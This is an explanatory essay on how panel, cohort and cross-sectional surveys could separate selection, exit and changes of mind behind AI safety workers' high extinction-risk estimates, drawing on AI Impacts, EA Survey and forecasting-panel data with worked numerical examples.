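# Who joins or who changes their mind: panel and cohort studies of AI risk estimates

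## The question and the arithmetic behind it

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people in it worry most that AI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control of its future. Researchers who survey people on the subject usually ask for a probability. People in the field use the term p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad permanent outcome, though the exact definition varies from survey to survey.

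People who work on AI safety give much higher values of p(doom) than most machine-learning researchers do. Sceptics may say the field attracts people who were already worried, while its members may say that people who study the problem closely come to see how serious it is. Both claims are about what the same person thought before joining and some years later, but most surveys record only what people thought on the day they answered.

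### Four explanations

Four processes could lie behind the gap, and several of them could operate at once.

- **Selection at entry.** People who join the field already held higher estimates than people who do not join.
- **Selective exit.** People with lower estimates leave the field at a higher rate than others, so the average among those who remain goes up although nobody has revised an estimate. The reverse could also happen. If people with very high estimates despair and quit, their departure pulls the average down.
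- **Within-person change.** This is the difference between one person's estimates at two dates. A researcher who joined at 10% and now answers 30% has changed by 20 points.
- **Period effects.** A period effect is a change that affects everyone at the same date, inside and outside the field. ChatGPT's release in November 2022, for instance, reached safety researchers and everyone else in the same week.

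A period effect that changes both groups' estimates equally cannot create a gap between them. But if a study follows only members of the field, and their estimates rise after some piece of news, the rise can be mistaken for an effect of membership.

### The debate over selection and incentives

Much of the public argument has taken place on online forums, and one thread shows how quickly people mix up the explanations. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which domain experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the chances of various catastrophes. The median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated the result in a thread called *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*. The forum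 is the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has sent many people into AI safety. The thread's title refers to Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for the research on superforecasting.

One commenter in the thread wrote that AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the dangers, and that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become safety experts in the first place. The incentive would act on people whose jobs already depend on the risk being high, so it would appear as within-person change, possibly in what they state and not in what they believe. The second claim describes selection into the field.

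The reply to the selection claim was that selection affects both groups. Perhaps only people with a p(doom) above 1% become safety researchers, but forecasters above 1% may already have left forecasting for AI safety, leaving the unworried ones behind. The size of this effect depends on the size of the pool. Suppose that those who joined AI safety averaged 15% and those who did not average 5%. If 50 out of 1,000 people joined, their departure lowered the outside average from 5.5% to 5%. If 40 out of 100 joined, it fell from 9% to 5%. The reply is therefore strong for a small, specialised group of forecasters and very weak for machine-learning researchers as a whole.

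The incentive claim met two objections. The first was that a person who wanted to become rich and famous would hardly choose AI safety research. The second was that the explanation is too easy to vary. AI developers profit from playing down the risk, so incentives explain low estimates just as well, and the same argument would apply to people who work on nuclear war or climate change. The commenter who raised the second objection accepted that motivated reasoning may play some part, but wanted further evidence before relying on it. That seems right. An incentive effect would produce evidence, such as estimates that rise once a person takes a paid job in the field, and nobody in the thread had data like that.

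The thread did contain one relevant figure: 42% of the tournament's domain experts, who gave higher risk estimates than the superforecasters, had attended effective altruism meetups, against 9% of the superforecasters. This does not show whether worry led people to attend meetups or attending made them worried. It also suggests selection into the sample, as distinct from selection into the field. Participation was voluntary, and one commenter argued that the typical AI expert would give a lower number than the experts who took part. The experts were not a sample of safety workers either. Another commenter had the impression that many of them had thought about existential risk little more than the median AI researcher, but later became less sure.

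A comment on another forum post, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, argues for selection by analogy. The commenter objected to treating a survey of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who work on long-term AI as representative of AI researchers generally, and compared this to inferring that most philosophers are theists from a survey of specialists in the philosophy of religion. The analogy is a good one, partly because it raises the same puzzle. We can't tell from the specialists' answers whether believers take up philosophy of religion or philosophers of religion come to believe.

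*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes a more elaborate argument, from the economist Philip Trammell, about who hears which arguments. People encounter an unusual claim and hear a first round of arguments for it. How compelling the arguments seem to each person equals the arguments' true strength plus a random error. Unimpressed people drop out, while impressed people raise their remaining objections and hear a second round, and so on. After a few rounds, most people who know the deeper arguments believe the claim, because only those persuaded by the earlier rounds ever heard the deeper ones.

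An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a five-step argument, 80% of those who hear each step accept it, and anyone who rejects a step stops listening. About 410 people hear the fifth step and about 328 accept it. So 80% of the people who heard the whole argument believe the conclusion, compared with about a third of the original 1,000. Each of the 672 sceptics rejected a step that most of its hearers accepted, so a believer who looks into any one sceptic's objection will correctly find that most people who considered the point disagree. Trammell's examples of claims that people encounter in this way include the value of AI safety research and the truth of Sikhism, so this reasoning applies generally and does not count against AI risk in particular.

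Raemon, a user of the forum LessWrong, where Noosphere89 posted the argument, replied that he or she had at first held back from accepting the case for AI risk because clever people can argue for false things. Raemon became more convinced over four years, partly by reading critics who seemed to miss the main points. On Raemon's account, the quality of the replies is itself evidence. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies count for something, but held that the selection effect is so hard to remove that arguments alone can supply only a limited amount of evidence. *In group "consensus" could just be selection effects* adds that the danger is greater where the arguments are qualitative, such as the claims that an AI system could combine high intelligence with almost any goal and that very different goals would lead a system to seek the same means. A calculation or an experiment can bring a doubter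 back into the discussion, while the effect of a qualitative argument depends much more on whether the listener happened to find it plausible.

Trammell's filter also makes it harder to separate selection from change of mind. A student might spend two years reading essays about AI risk, raise her estimate from 5% to 15%, and then take a job in the field. Her ten-point increase counts as selection at entry if a study starts from her first day at work, but as within-person change if it starts from the first essay she read. Joining a field has no single natural date, so any study has to choose one and state it.

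In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compares selective exit from a group in crisis to the cooling of a cloud of trapped atoms, in which the fastest atoms escape with more than their share of the energy. His human example is the cult in *When Prophecy Fails*, whose flying saucer did not arrive. One member left at once, and Yudkowsky asks whether the first to leave is likely to be an average member or a relatively sceptical one who had been restraining the others. *EA is probably undergoing “Evaporative Cooling” right now*, a forum post from December 2022, applied the idea to effective altruism after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main funders. It predicts that the less committed will leave and that those who remain will be worse at noticing their own mistakes, but it does not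 count leavers. Even if many people did leave, that would not show whether average p(doom) in AI safety had changed, since a person can leave effective altruism and stay in AI safety, and the people least attached to the movement need not have been the least worried about AI.

The best-known mechanism for within-person change is group polarisation, in which people who deliberate together often end up with more extreme versions of the views they started with. This can be rational, because each member learns something from the others. In *Extremism and Social Learning*, however, Glaeser and Sunstein (2009) think it more likely in many settings that people are "Credulous Bayesians", who learn from others but adjust too little for the peculiarities of the situation. For example, a newcomer who meets ten worried colleagues should give their agreement less weight if all ten were persuaded by the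 same book. Group polarisation also combines with the departure of sceptics, which changes the discussion among those who remain.

### Cross-sections, cohorts and panels

Each of these arguments describes a process that could happen. Researchers need data to determine whether it did, and what they can conclude depends on how they collected the data.

A **cross-section** is a survey that questions a group of people once. For example, 200 safety researchers might answer a questionnaire in May 2024 and give an average p(doom) of 25%. Comparing that result with a similar survey of people outside the field can measure the gap between the two groups' estimates, but it can't show how the gap arose.

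A **repeated cross-section** is a survey run several times without following the same individuals. If the organisers send the questionnaire again in May 2025 to whoever then works in the field, and the average is 28%, they know the average rose three points but not whether anyone raised their estimate.

An **entry cohort** is everyone who joined the field in the same year. Suppose a 2024 survey also asks respondents when they joined, and the average risk estimate is 30% in the 2018 cohort and 20% in the 2023 cohort. The older cohort may have become more worried over time, lost its sceptics, or been more worried from the start. Also, any two of entry year, survey year and time in the field determine the third.

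A **panel** surveys the same people repeatedly. If Ana answers 10% in 2022 and 25% in 2024, and Ben answers 30% both times, the panel shows that Ana's estimate rose while Ben's stayed the same, which a series of averages can't show. Its weakness is attrition, which occurs when people answer one wave but not a later one. Attrition is different from field exit, in which a person stops working in or engaging with AI safety. Someone who has left the field may still answer surveys, and someone still in it may be too busy to.

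Political scientists have long used both kinds of data. *The Shift Toward Extremity Among Self-Identified Moderate Partisans* uses the American National Election Studies, a series of voter surveys, from 1972 to 2024. By 2020 and 2024, people who called themselves moderate Democrats or Republicans were more likely to place themselves at the extreme ends of scales on social benefits, health care and race than at the midpoint. Yearly averages don't show whether moderates changed their views or people with stronger views began to call themselves moderate, so the study also uses panel data. The same problem arises with the label "AI safety researcher", because the people it describes change from year to year.

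### Splitting the gap into parts

Suppose that researchers had asked everyone who ever joined the field for a p(doom) at the moment of joining. Call that answer the person's baseline. The gap between members and outsiders then splits into three parts:

members' mean now − outsiders' mean
= (all entrants' baseline − outsiders' mean)
\+ (current members' baseline − all entrants' baseline)
\+ (current members' mean now − current members' baseline)

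The equation always holds because the intermediate quantities cancel. On the right-hand side, the first part measures selection at entry, the second measures selective exit, and the last measures the change among people who stayed.

In a hypothetical example, outsiders' average risk estimate is 5% and current members' is 25%. At baseline, all entrants averaged 15%, and those who are still members averaged 18%. The 20-point gap between outsiders and current members is made up of 10 points from entry (15 − 5), 3 from exit (18 − 15) and 7 from change since entry (25 − 18). If 30% of entrants have left, the leavers' average baseline must have been 8%, because 70% of 18 plus 30% of 8 is 15.

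One reason the seven points of change need more care than the rest is the period effect. The example assumes that outsiders were at 5% all along. If they rose from 5% to 9% while members rose from 18% to 25%, today's gap is 16 points, and four of the members' seven points of change also occurred outside the field. The sum becomes 10 + 3 + (7 − 4) = 16. In a study that followed only members, all seven points would have appeared to be the field's effect.

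Outsiders in general may also be the wrong comparison, because people who start at 18% might react more strongly to the same news than people who start at 5%. A study therefore needs a **comparison group** of similar people who did not join, measured at the same dates. If people who also began at 18% but took other jobs reached 23% over the same years, joining could explain only the remaining two points. Attributing even those two points to joining assumes that members would have changed as much as the comparison group if they had never joined.

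The other complication is that people may leave because they changed their minds. For example, ten people might all join at 18%. Over some years, five rise to 25% and five fall to 11%, and the five who fell then leave. Because all ten had the same baseline, the equation shows no selective exit and a seven-point change among those who stayed. Yet the average change across all ten is zero, and the field's average rose only because the people who became less worried left. To detect this, a study has to keep surveying people after they leave.

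The share of the gap due to entry also depends on the scale. In percentage points, entry accounts for half of the gap in the example. In odds, entry moves the estimate from 5% to 15% and multiplies the odds of doom by about 3.4, while going from 15% to 18% multiplies them by about 1.2 and going from 18% to 25% by about 1.5. Entry therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Many surveys also report medians, which can stay the same when most estimates change. If five people go from 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50% to 10, 14, 15, 30 and 60%, four have raised their estimates and the median is still 15%.

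### Fields with the same averages

The example below gives only yearly averages, without baselines, which is closer to what surveys of the field usually offer. It uses two invented fields of 100 people each.

In the first field, 60 people estimate the risk at 16% in both years. The other 40 estimate it at 6% in the first year and then leave, and 40 newcomers who estimate it at 26% replace them. The average rises from 12% ((60 × 16% + 40 × 6%) / 100) to 20%, although nobody changes their mind.

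In the second field, nobody joined or left, but everyone raised their estimate by eight percentage points, so the average again rose from 12% to 20%.

Averages alone cannot distinguish these fields. The spread of answers might help a little, but it won't always be enough. Suppose that in a third field, 60 people stay at 16% and the other 40 move from 6% to 26%. Each year's answers are then identical to those in the first field, even though the sceptics were replaced in the first field and changed their minds in the third. Only a record that links each person's two answers can distinguish these two cases.

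| Invented field | First year | Second year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 60 people at 16%, 40 at 6% | The same 60 at 16%, 40 newcomers at 26% | 12% to 20% |
| Everyone moves | 100 people, averaging 12% | The same 100, each 8 points higher | 12% to 20% |
| Sceptics convinced | 60 people at 16%, 40 at 6% | The same 60 at 16%, the same 40 at 26% | 12% to 20% |

Such a record would not show whether 20% is a sensible estimate. The 40 newcomers at 26% may have joined because they understood the evidence sooner than others, or because they were temperamentally anxious. The 40 who raised their estimates from 6% may have learned something, or may have adopted their colleagues' opinion. Selection and change of mind could each produce an estimate that is far too high, about right, or too low, and deciding which requires evidence about AI.

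## What the surveys ask, and how wording moves the answer

The invented example above put members of the field at 25% and outsiders at 5%. Two real surveys produced the same medians, but their organisers asked the two groups different questions. It helps to know how much of the gap depends on the wording before asking how it arose.

### Who answered

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders working on AI safety and other existential risks, asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, nine people gave 70% or more, and nobody gave less than 5%.

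These figures cover only the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers publicly, and people who declined may have held different views. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and one commenter guessed that the invited circle represents about 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The question doesn't mention AI, so the answers may be somewhat higher than the same people's p(doom). One respondent, for example, put most of the probability on indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

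The usual comparison is with the surveys of machine-learning researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues took part. On the most general question about extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, the median on the same question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

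The summit median is therefore 20 points above the machine-learning researchers' 2023 median and 15 points above their 2024 median, or five times and two and a half times as high. The summit mean is 18 points above the researchers' 2023 mean and 16 points above their 2024 mean, but only about twice as high as either. Fourteen months also separate the 2024 round from the summit survey, and a period effect could have shifted everyone's estimates in that time.

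Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared safety researchers with other experts in one survey. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated". Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

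The gap is wide, but nobody can convert agreement scores into probabilities, and the group of safety researchers is tiny. The published shares of each profession (66.3% academics and 9.3% safety researchers, for example) don't fit a total of 111 people but do fit 86, which would make eight safety researchers.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts. The 2023 AI Impacts data show a similar pattern. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues note that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned, so the data don't show whether thinking about it raises their estimates.

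### Three wordings for one sample

AI Impacts tested the effect of wording in its 2023 survey by showing each participant one of three versions of a question. About half gave their probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. For about a quarter, AI Impacts replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter saw the first version with "within the next 100 years" added. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, according to its *FAQ*, so the three groups should have held the same views on average.

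Earlier in the survey, almost everyone also answered a separate question about the long-run impact on humanity of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines will exist at some point, respondents divided 100% among five kinds of impact, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

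| Question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors, 2023: general wording | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Machine-learning authors, 2023: inability to control AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Machine-learning authors, 2023: general wording with a time limit | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Machine-learning authors, 2023: "extremely bad" impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | None | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
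| Summit attendees, 2026: extinction or disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34.1% |

Asking about a catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control AI produced higher answers than asking about a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general, even though the first is one kind of the second and so cannot be more probable. The means differed by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce), and the same two wordings gave the same two medians in 2022. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the catastrophe easier to imagine.

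All three wordings also combine extinction with disempowerment, and AI Impacts says it doesn't know how participants divided their probability between the two. One summit respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were still around. So two people who expect the same future could give very different numbers.

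Some surveys ask about much less severe outcomes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by MIT researchers that defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach that level by 2030. Someone could agree with all of those judgements and still have a p(doom) of 1%.

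Adding the time limit "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean by 1.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and left the median at 5%. Participants may think that nearly all the risk falls within this century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit. A shorter limit could matter a great deal, since someone who expects advanced AI in 2060 could put the risk at 20% by 2100 and almost nothing by 2035.

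A conditional question asks people to assume that something has happened, in this case that advanced AI exists. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that advanced AI will ever exist, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it does. If only advanced AI could cause the catastrophe, their unconditional estimate is 20%. The conditional answer should therefore be at least as high as the unconditional one.

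The 2023 participants' answers went the other way, averaging 9.0% on the conditional question and about 16.6% across the three unconditional wordings, although these were largely the same people in the same sitting. The format may explain this, because people dividing 100% among five outcomes must leave room for the other four, while people filling in a single blank can write any number. "Extremely bad" may also mean something different from extinction or disempowerment. The effect of conditioning was too small to detect given the other differences between the questions.

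Most machine-learning researchers give low estimates and a minority give very high ones, which pulls the mean to about three times the median. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* mistakenly reported the 2023 survey's median of 5% as the "mean prediction".

Medians can also jump because people favour round numbers. Portfolio reports that 51% of the 2024 participants, across all three wordings, gave at least 10%. With slightly fewer such answers, the median would have dropped below 10%, possibly back to 5%. The median doubled between 2023 and 2024 while the mean rose two points, and the mean is probably the better guide to how much opinion moved.

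The wording of a question can determine whether opinion seems to have changed. On the conditional question, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" impact fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, and the share of participants who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The mean on the general wording barely changed over the same period, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

The mean answers to the three risk wordings differ by at most five points, and the summit attendees are about 15 to 20 points above all three, so the choice among these wordings can't explain the whole gap. Changing the answer format might have a larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others saw the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1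 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts replies that, to its knowledge, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. Both points are fair, but no one has tried the same format on safety researchers, so it's unclear whether their answers would fall as far.

### A vote share reported as a probability

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. Panellists predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The institute initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

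Two users of the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her expected vote share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%, so she would answer about 23%, more than twice her own probability. The two would match only if she trusted the panel to judge perfectly.

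The institute's researchers chose the design because in 2030 they will be able to count the votes and score the predictions, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They accepted the criticism of how they had reported the result, though. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute also corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the forum, according to a comment there.

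Rewording the report couldn't settle what the panellists had meant. At least one of them said afterwards that he had given his own probability by mistake, and others may have done the same without noticing. One critic suggested asking separately in future for the panellist's own probability and for a prediction that the institute can score. That seems a good solution, but if a panel changed its question midway, the panellist in the example might write 10% in one wave and 22.5% in the next simply because she had now read the question properly.

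### Apparent changes of mind

Even in a panel, someone's answer can change when their mind hasn't. Measurement error is the difference between the number a person gives on a given day and the estimate they would settle on if they could answer many times. It can come from rounding, mood, a recent news story or a different reading of "disempowerment".

Suppose 100 people work in AI safety. Fifty have a settled estimate of 15% and fifty have a settled estimate of 35%. In each survey, every person gives a number ten points above or below their settled estimate, with equal chance. In the first wave, 25 people answer 5%, 50 answer 25% and 25 answer 45%, for an average of 25%. A year later nobody has changed their mind, and the average is 25% again, but about half of them give an answer 20 points higher or lower than last year's.

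The errors cancel out in the overall average, but they don't cancel for people whom a researcher picks because of their first answer. Everyone who answered 45% has a settled estimate of 35%, so their second answers average 35%. Everyone who answered 5% has a settled estimate of 15%, and their second answers average 15%. The most worried people seem to have calmed down and the least worried seem to have become alarmed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In simple cases like this one, the expected second answer is

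expected second answer = average + r × (first answer − average)

where r is the reliability of the question, the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. In the example r is 0.5, so people who first answered 45% should average 25 + 0.5 × (45 − 25) = 35%.

This could distort a study of joining in particular, because people may take a job in the field when they are unusually worried. If those who answered 45% are the ones who join, the study will show a baseline of 45% and a later average of 35%. That would overstate selection at entry by ten points and make it look as if working in AI safety makes people less worried. A course that recruits sceptics has the opposite problem, since people who answered 5% at the start would average 15% at the end even if the course had no effect on them.

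One remedy is to ask for two baseline answers a few weeks apart, choose people by the first and measure change from the second. A comparison group with the same first answers also helps if its answers are equally noisy, because they should drift back by the same amount. The two baseline answers also let researchers estimate r, since few people will have had a reason to change their minds in between.

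None of this removes the effect of changing the question. If everyone in a panel got the general AI Impacts wording one year and the loss-of-control wording the next, the median might double, and averaging the answers would not show why. The same problem arises when one person answers the AI Impacts survey in two different years and happens to get a different wording each time.

### Why log-odds suit changes better

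Researchers also have to choose a unit for change. Percentage points are familiar, but in percentage points a move from 1% to 6% equals a move from 50% to 55%, even though the first multiplies a person's estimate of catastrophe by six and the second raises it by only a tenth.

Odds handle this better. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

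log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is the reason to prefer log-odds. Under this rule, new odds equal old odds multiplied by a number that measures how strongly the evidence favours one possibility over the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the same evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, wherever they started.

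Suppose safety researchers start at 25% and other machine-learning researchers at 5%. Both groups see a worrying result and agree that it is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Their odds double, so the safety researchers rise 15 percentage points to 40%, and the others rise about 4.5 points to 9.5%. Subtracting one change from the other, as in the earlier example of a period effect, leaves 10.5 points that look like an effect of working in the field. In log-odds, both groups moved by about 0.69, so the difference is zero.

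The log-odds scale is sensitive to small differences near zero. A fall from 1% to 0.1% is a change of 2.3, slightly more than a rise from 25% to 75%, and an answer of 0% has no finite log-odds. AI Impacts suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent. If so, small differences in rounding could outweigh real changes of mind. A study can reduce this problem by letting people enter decimals, setting a minimum value (such as 0.1%) before anyone sees the data, and checking whether its conclusions also hold in percentage points.

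## The EA Survey's yearly averages, 2015 to 2024

The summit survey recorded the views of leaders in the field once, whereas members of the effective altruism (EA) movement have answered a survey in most years since 2014. Over that time, AI risk has risen from well behind global poverty to a tie for first place among their priorities. Either changes of mind or turnover in membership could produce this rise, and the published results are mostly yearly averages, which cannot distinguish between the two.

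### Who answers and what they rate

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the survey, which began as a volunteer project. Nobody has a list of everyone in effective altruism, so the organisers can't draw a random sample. Instead, they circulate a link and let people decide whether they belong. For the 2017 round, McGeoch and Hurford contacted more than 300 groups and individuals who might share the link, and gave each channel its own tracking tag. They kept only the answers of people who said they could "however loosely" be described as effective altruists. The 2024 invitation, *Please take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), was open to anyone who broadly identified with the movement or engaged with it at all.

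The results depend on which channels bring people to the survey. McGeoch and Hurford found that people from different channels favoured different causes, and they illustrated the risk with an invented example. A blog has 500 readers in the movement, all men, and 400 of them answer. A Facebook group has 1,000 members, all women, and 100 of them answer. Men are then a third of the population but 80% of the sample. The survey could overstate worry about AI in the same way if its link spread mainly on sites where people worry about AI. According to Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, the organisers have few or no benchmarks to check the sample against, so even changes from year to year are uncertain.

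Respondents rate each cause from 1 to 5. A 1 means the cause should get no resources, and a 2 means it isn't a priority but should get some. A 3 means it deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities. A 4 means it is a near-top priority, and a 5 means it is the top priority.

The scale measures how much priority AI risk should get, which is different from p(doom). Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% may answer 5 because extinction would be an immense loss and few people work on preventing it, while someone at 40% may answer 3 because they doubt more money would help. In 2024, people tended to rate AI risk higher if they thought the very long-term future was the most important consideration in doing good, or if they were comfortable supporting projects with a low probability of a large impact. A person who comes to accept either idea could move from 3 to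 5 without changing their p(doom).

### A rise with several possible causes

Global poverty was the most common top priority in the early rounds. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Cundy 2016) reported that 37% of respondents chose it, and *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (McCormick 2017) put the figure at about 41%, against about 16% for AI. The share who thought AI should get no resources had fallen from about 16% in the earlier surveys to about 6% in 2017.

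In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024*, AI risk tied with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause. About 70% of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority, while 35% rated AI risk the top priority and 30% rated global health and poverty the top priority. In 2017, 62.7% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. The Bay Area supplied under 4% of that sample, so the overall figure was about 45%. It rose by about 25 points over the next seven years. Extra Bay Area respondents can't explain much of that rise, because doubling their share of the 2017 sample would have added less than one point.

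Other changes in who answered are harder to rule out. In 2019, climate change overtook AI risk in the number of top-priority ratings. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, it was unclear without panel data whether this came from uneven sampling, long-standing members changing their preferences, or new recruits with different priorities. The *EA Survey 2020* similarly warns that the whole trend since 2015 may reflect people who favoured causes with near-term benefits, such as global poverty, dropping out while people more concerned with the long-term future joined.

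The fall in the number of respondents after 2022 shows how much this could matter. About 3,000 people rated causes that year, and *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan) gives roughly 1,850 for 2024. Suppose all 1,850 had also answered in 2022, none had changed their mind, and 70% rated AI risk a top or near-top priority both times. If only half of the other 1,150 had done so in 2022, the overall figure that year would have been about 62%. It would then have risen eight points by 2024 only because some people stopped answering. In fact, some of the 2024 respondents were new, and they could have made this effect larger or smaller.

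### Entry year, survey year and time in the community

Respondents also report when they joined, so researchers can follow entry cohorts from one survey to the next. However, this does not fully separate the effects of entry year, survey year and tenure (the number of years since a person joined), because any two of these variables determine the third.

The table below gives invented average ratings of AI risk for three cohorts in three surveys.

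| Joined in | 2018 survey | 2020 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 2016 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 2018 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Every cohort rises by 0.2 between surveys, and in any one survey each cohort is 0.1 below the cohort that joined two years earlier. At least three accounts fit all nine numbers exactly, even if nobody ever leaves:

- Membership persuades people. Each year in the community adds 0.1 to a person's rating, and each year's recruits arrive with ratings 0.05 higher than the previous year's. Outside events have no effect.
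- Outside events persuade everyone. Each calendar year adds 0.1 to every member's rating, and each year's recruits are by disposition 0.05 lower than the previous year's. Membership has no effect.
- Membership and outside events each add 0.05 a year, and recruits are the same every year.

Some algebra shows why the data can't choose between them. Let c be the effect of joining one year later, p the effect of answering one calendar year later, and t the effect of one more year of tenure. Because tenure is survey year minus entry year,

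c × entry year + p × survey year + t × tenure
= (c − t) × entry year + (p + t) × survey year

The survey data determine only c − t, which is −0.05 in the table, and p + t, which is 0.1. Any value of t fits the data if c and p are chosen to match. A researcher who assumes that recruits are alike every year sets c to zero and gets the third account, but that result depends entirely on the assumption.

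Even a panel couldn't separate the effect of a person's tenure from the effect of the calendar year, because the two advance together. Ratings from a comparison group outside the community might help by revealing p, the effect of the calendar year. A sudden jump in every cohort at the same date would also be easier to interpret than a steady rise, because membership and recruitment are unlikely to cause such a jump.

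### Veterans and newcomers

In 2017 many people in effective altruism believed that newcomers arrived caring mostly about global poverty and moved towards causes such as AI as they learned more. Hurford and Barnett (2017) tested this by comparing veterans, who had learned about the movement in 2013 or earlier, with people who had learned about it later. The veterans were far less likely to rate poverty a top or near-top priority, although most of them still did. About half of the veterans rated AI that highly, compared with a smaller share of newcomers. The differences were in the same direction for every cut-off year from 2011 to 2015.

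If newcomers will later think as veterans do now, these results suggest that exposure to the movement changes minds. But veterans may never have favoured poverty as a cause as much as newcomers do. Hurford and Barnett checked this possibility against the 2015 survey and found the opposite pattern, with newcomers less favourable to poverty than veterans.

This reversal is hard to reconcile with the popular story that newcomers always start with poverty and then move on. If that were true, newcomers should have cared more about poverty than veterans did in 2015 too. The people who joined between the two surveys may have cared unusually strongly about poverty. Alternatively, veterans may have come to care less about it over those two years, or the veterans who cared most about it may have stopped answering. The authors leaned towards the first explanation but called the data "not entirely clear".

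They were more confident about AI, arguing that the overall shift towards it and newcomers' lower support together suggested that exposure increases support. They had some direct evidence, having matched 184 people who answered in both 2015 and 2017. Comparing veterans with newcomers adds little to this because, like a single column of the table above, it can't separate the effect of tenure from differences between recruits.

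The recruits probably also differed. Cundy found that 20% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI, more than through any other source. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* found that newer members were less likely to use LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, and that users of those sites gave AI more support. When the analysts adjusted for membership of such groups and other factors, the year a person first heard of the movement made little difference to most ratings.

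So the gap between veterans and newcomers may largely be a gap between people who use these forums and people who don't. But it's unclear whether the forum use or the worry about AI came first. Some people may have found LessWrong because they were already worried about AI, in which case the adjustment correctly removes a difference that existed at entry. Others may have become worried after joining the movement and reading the forums, in which case the adjustment removes part of the change of mind it was meant to detect. The 2018 models also explained at most 17% of the variation in people's priorities.

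By 2022 the pattern had changed again. People who had joined more recently gave higher ratings to most kinds of cause, including the group that contained AI risk. Because the higher ratings were so widespread, they may reflect how these people used the scale more than their views on AI.

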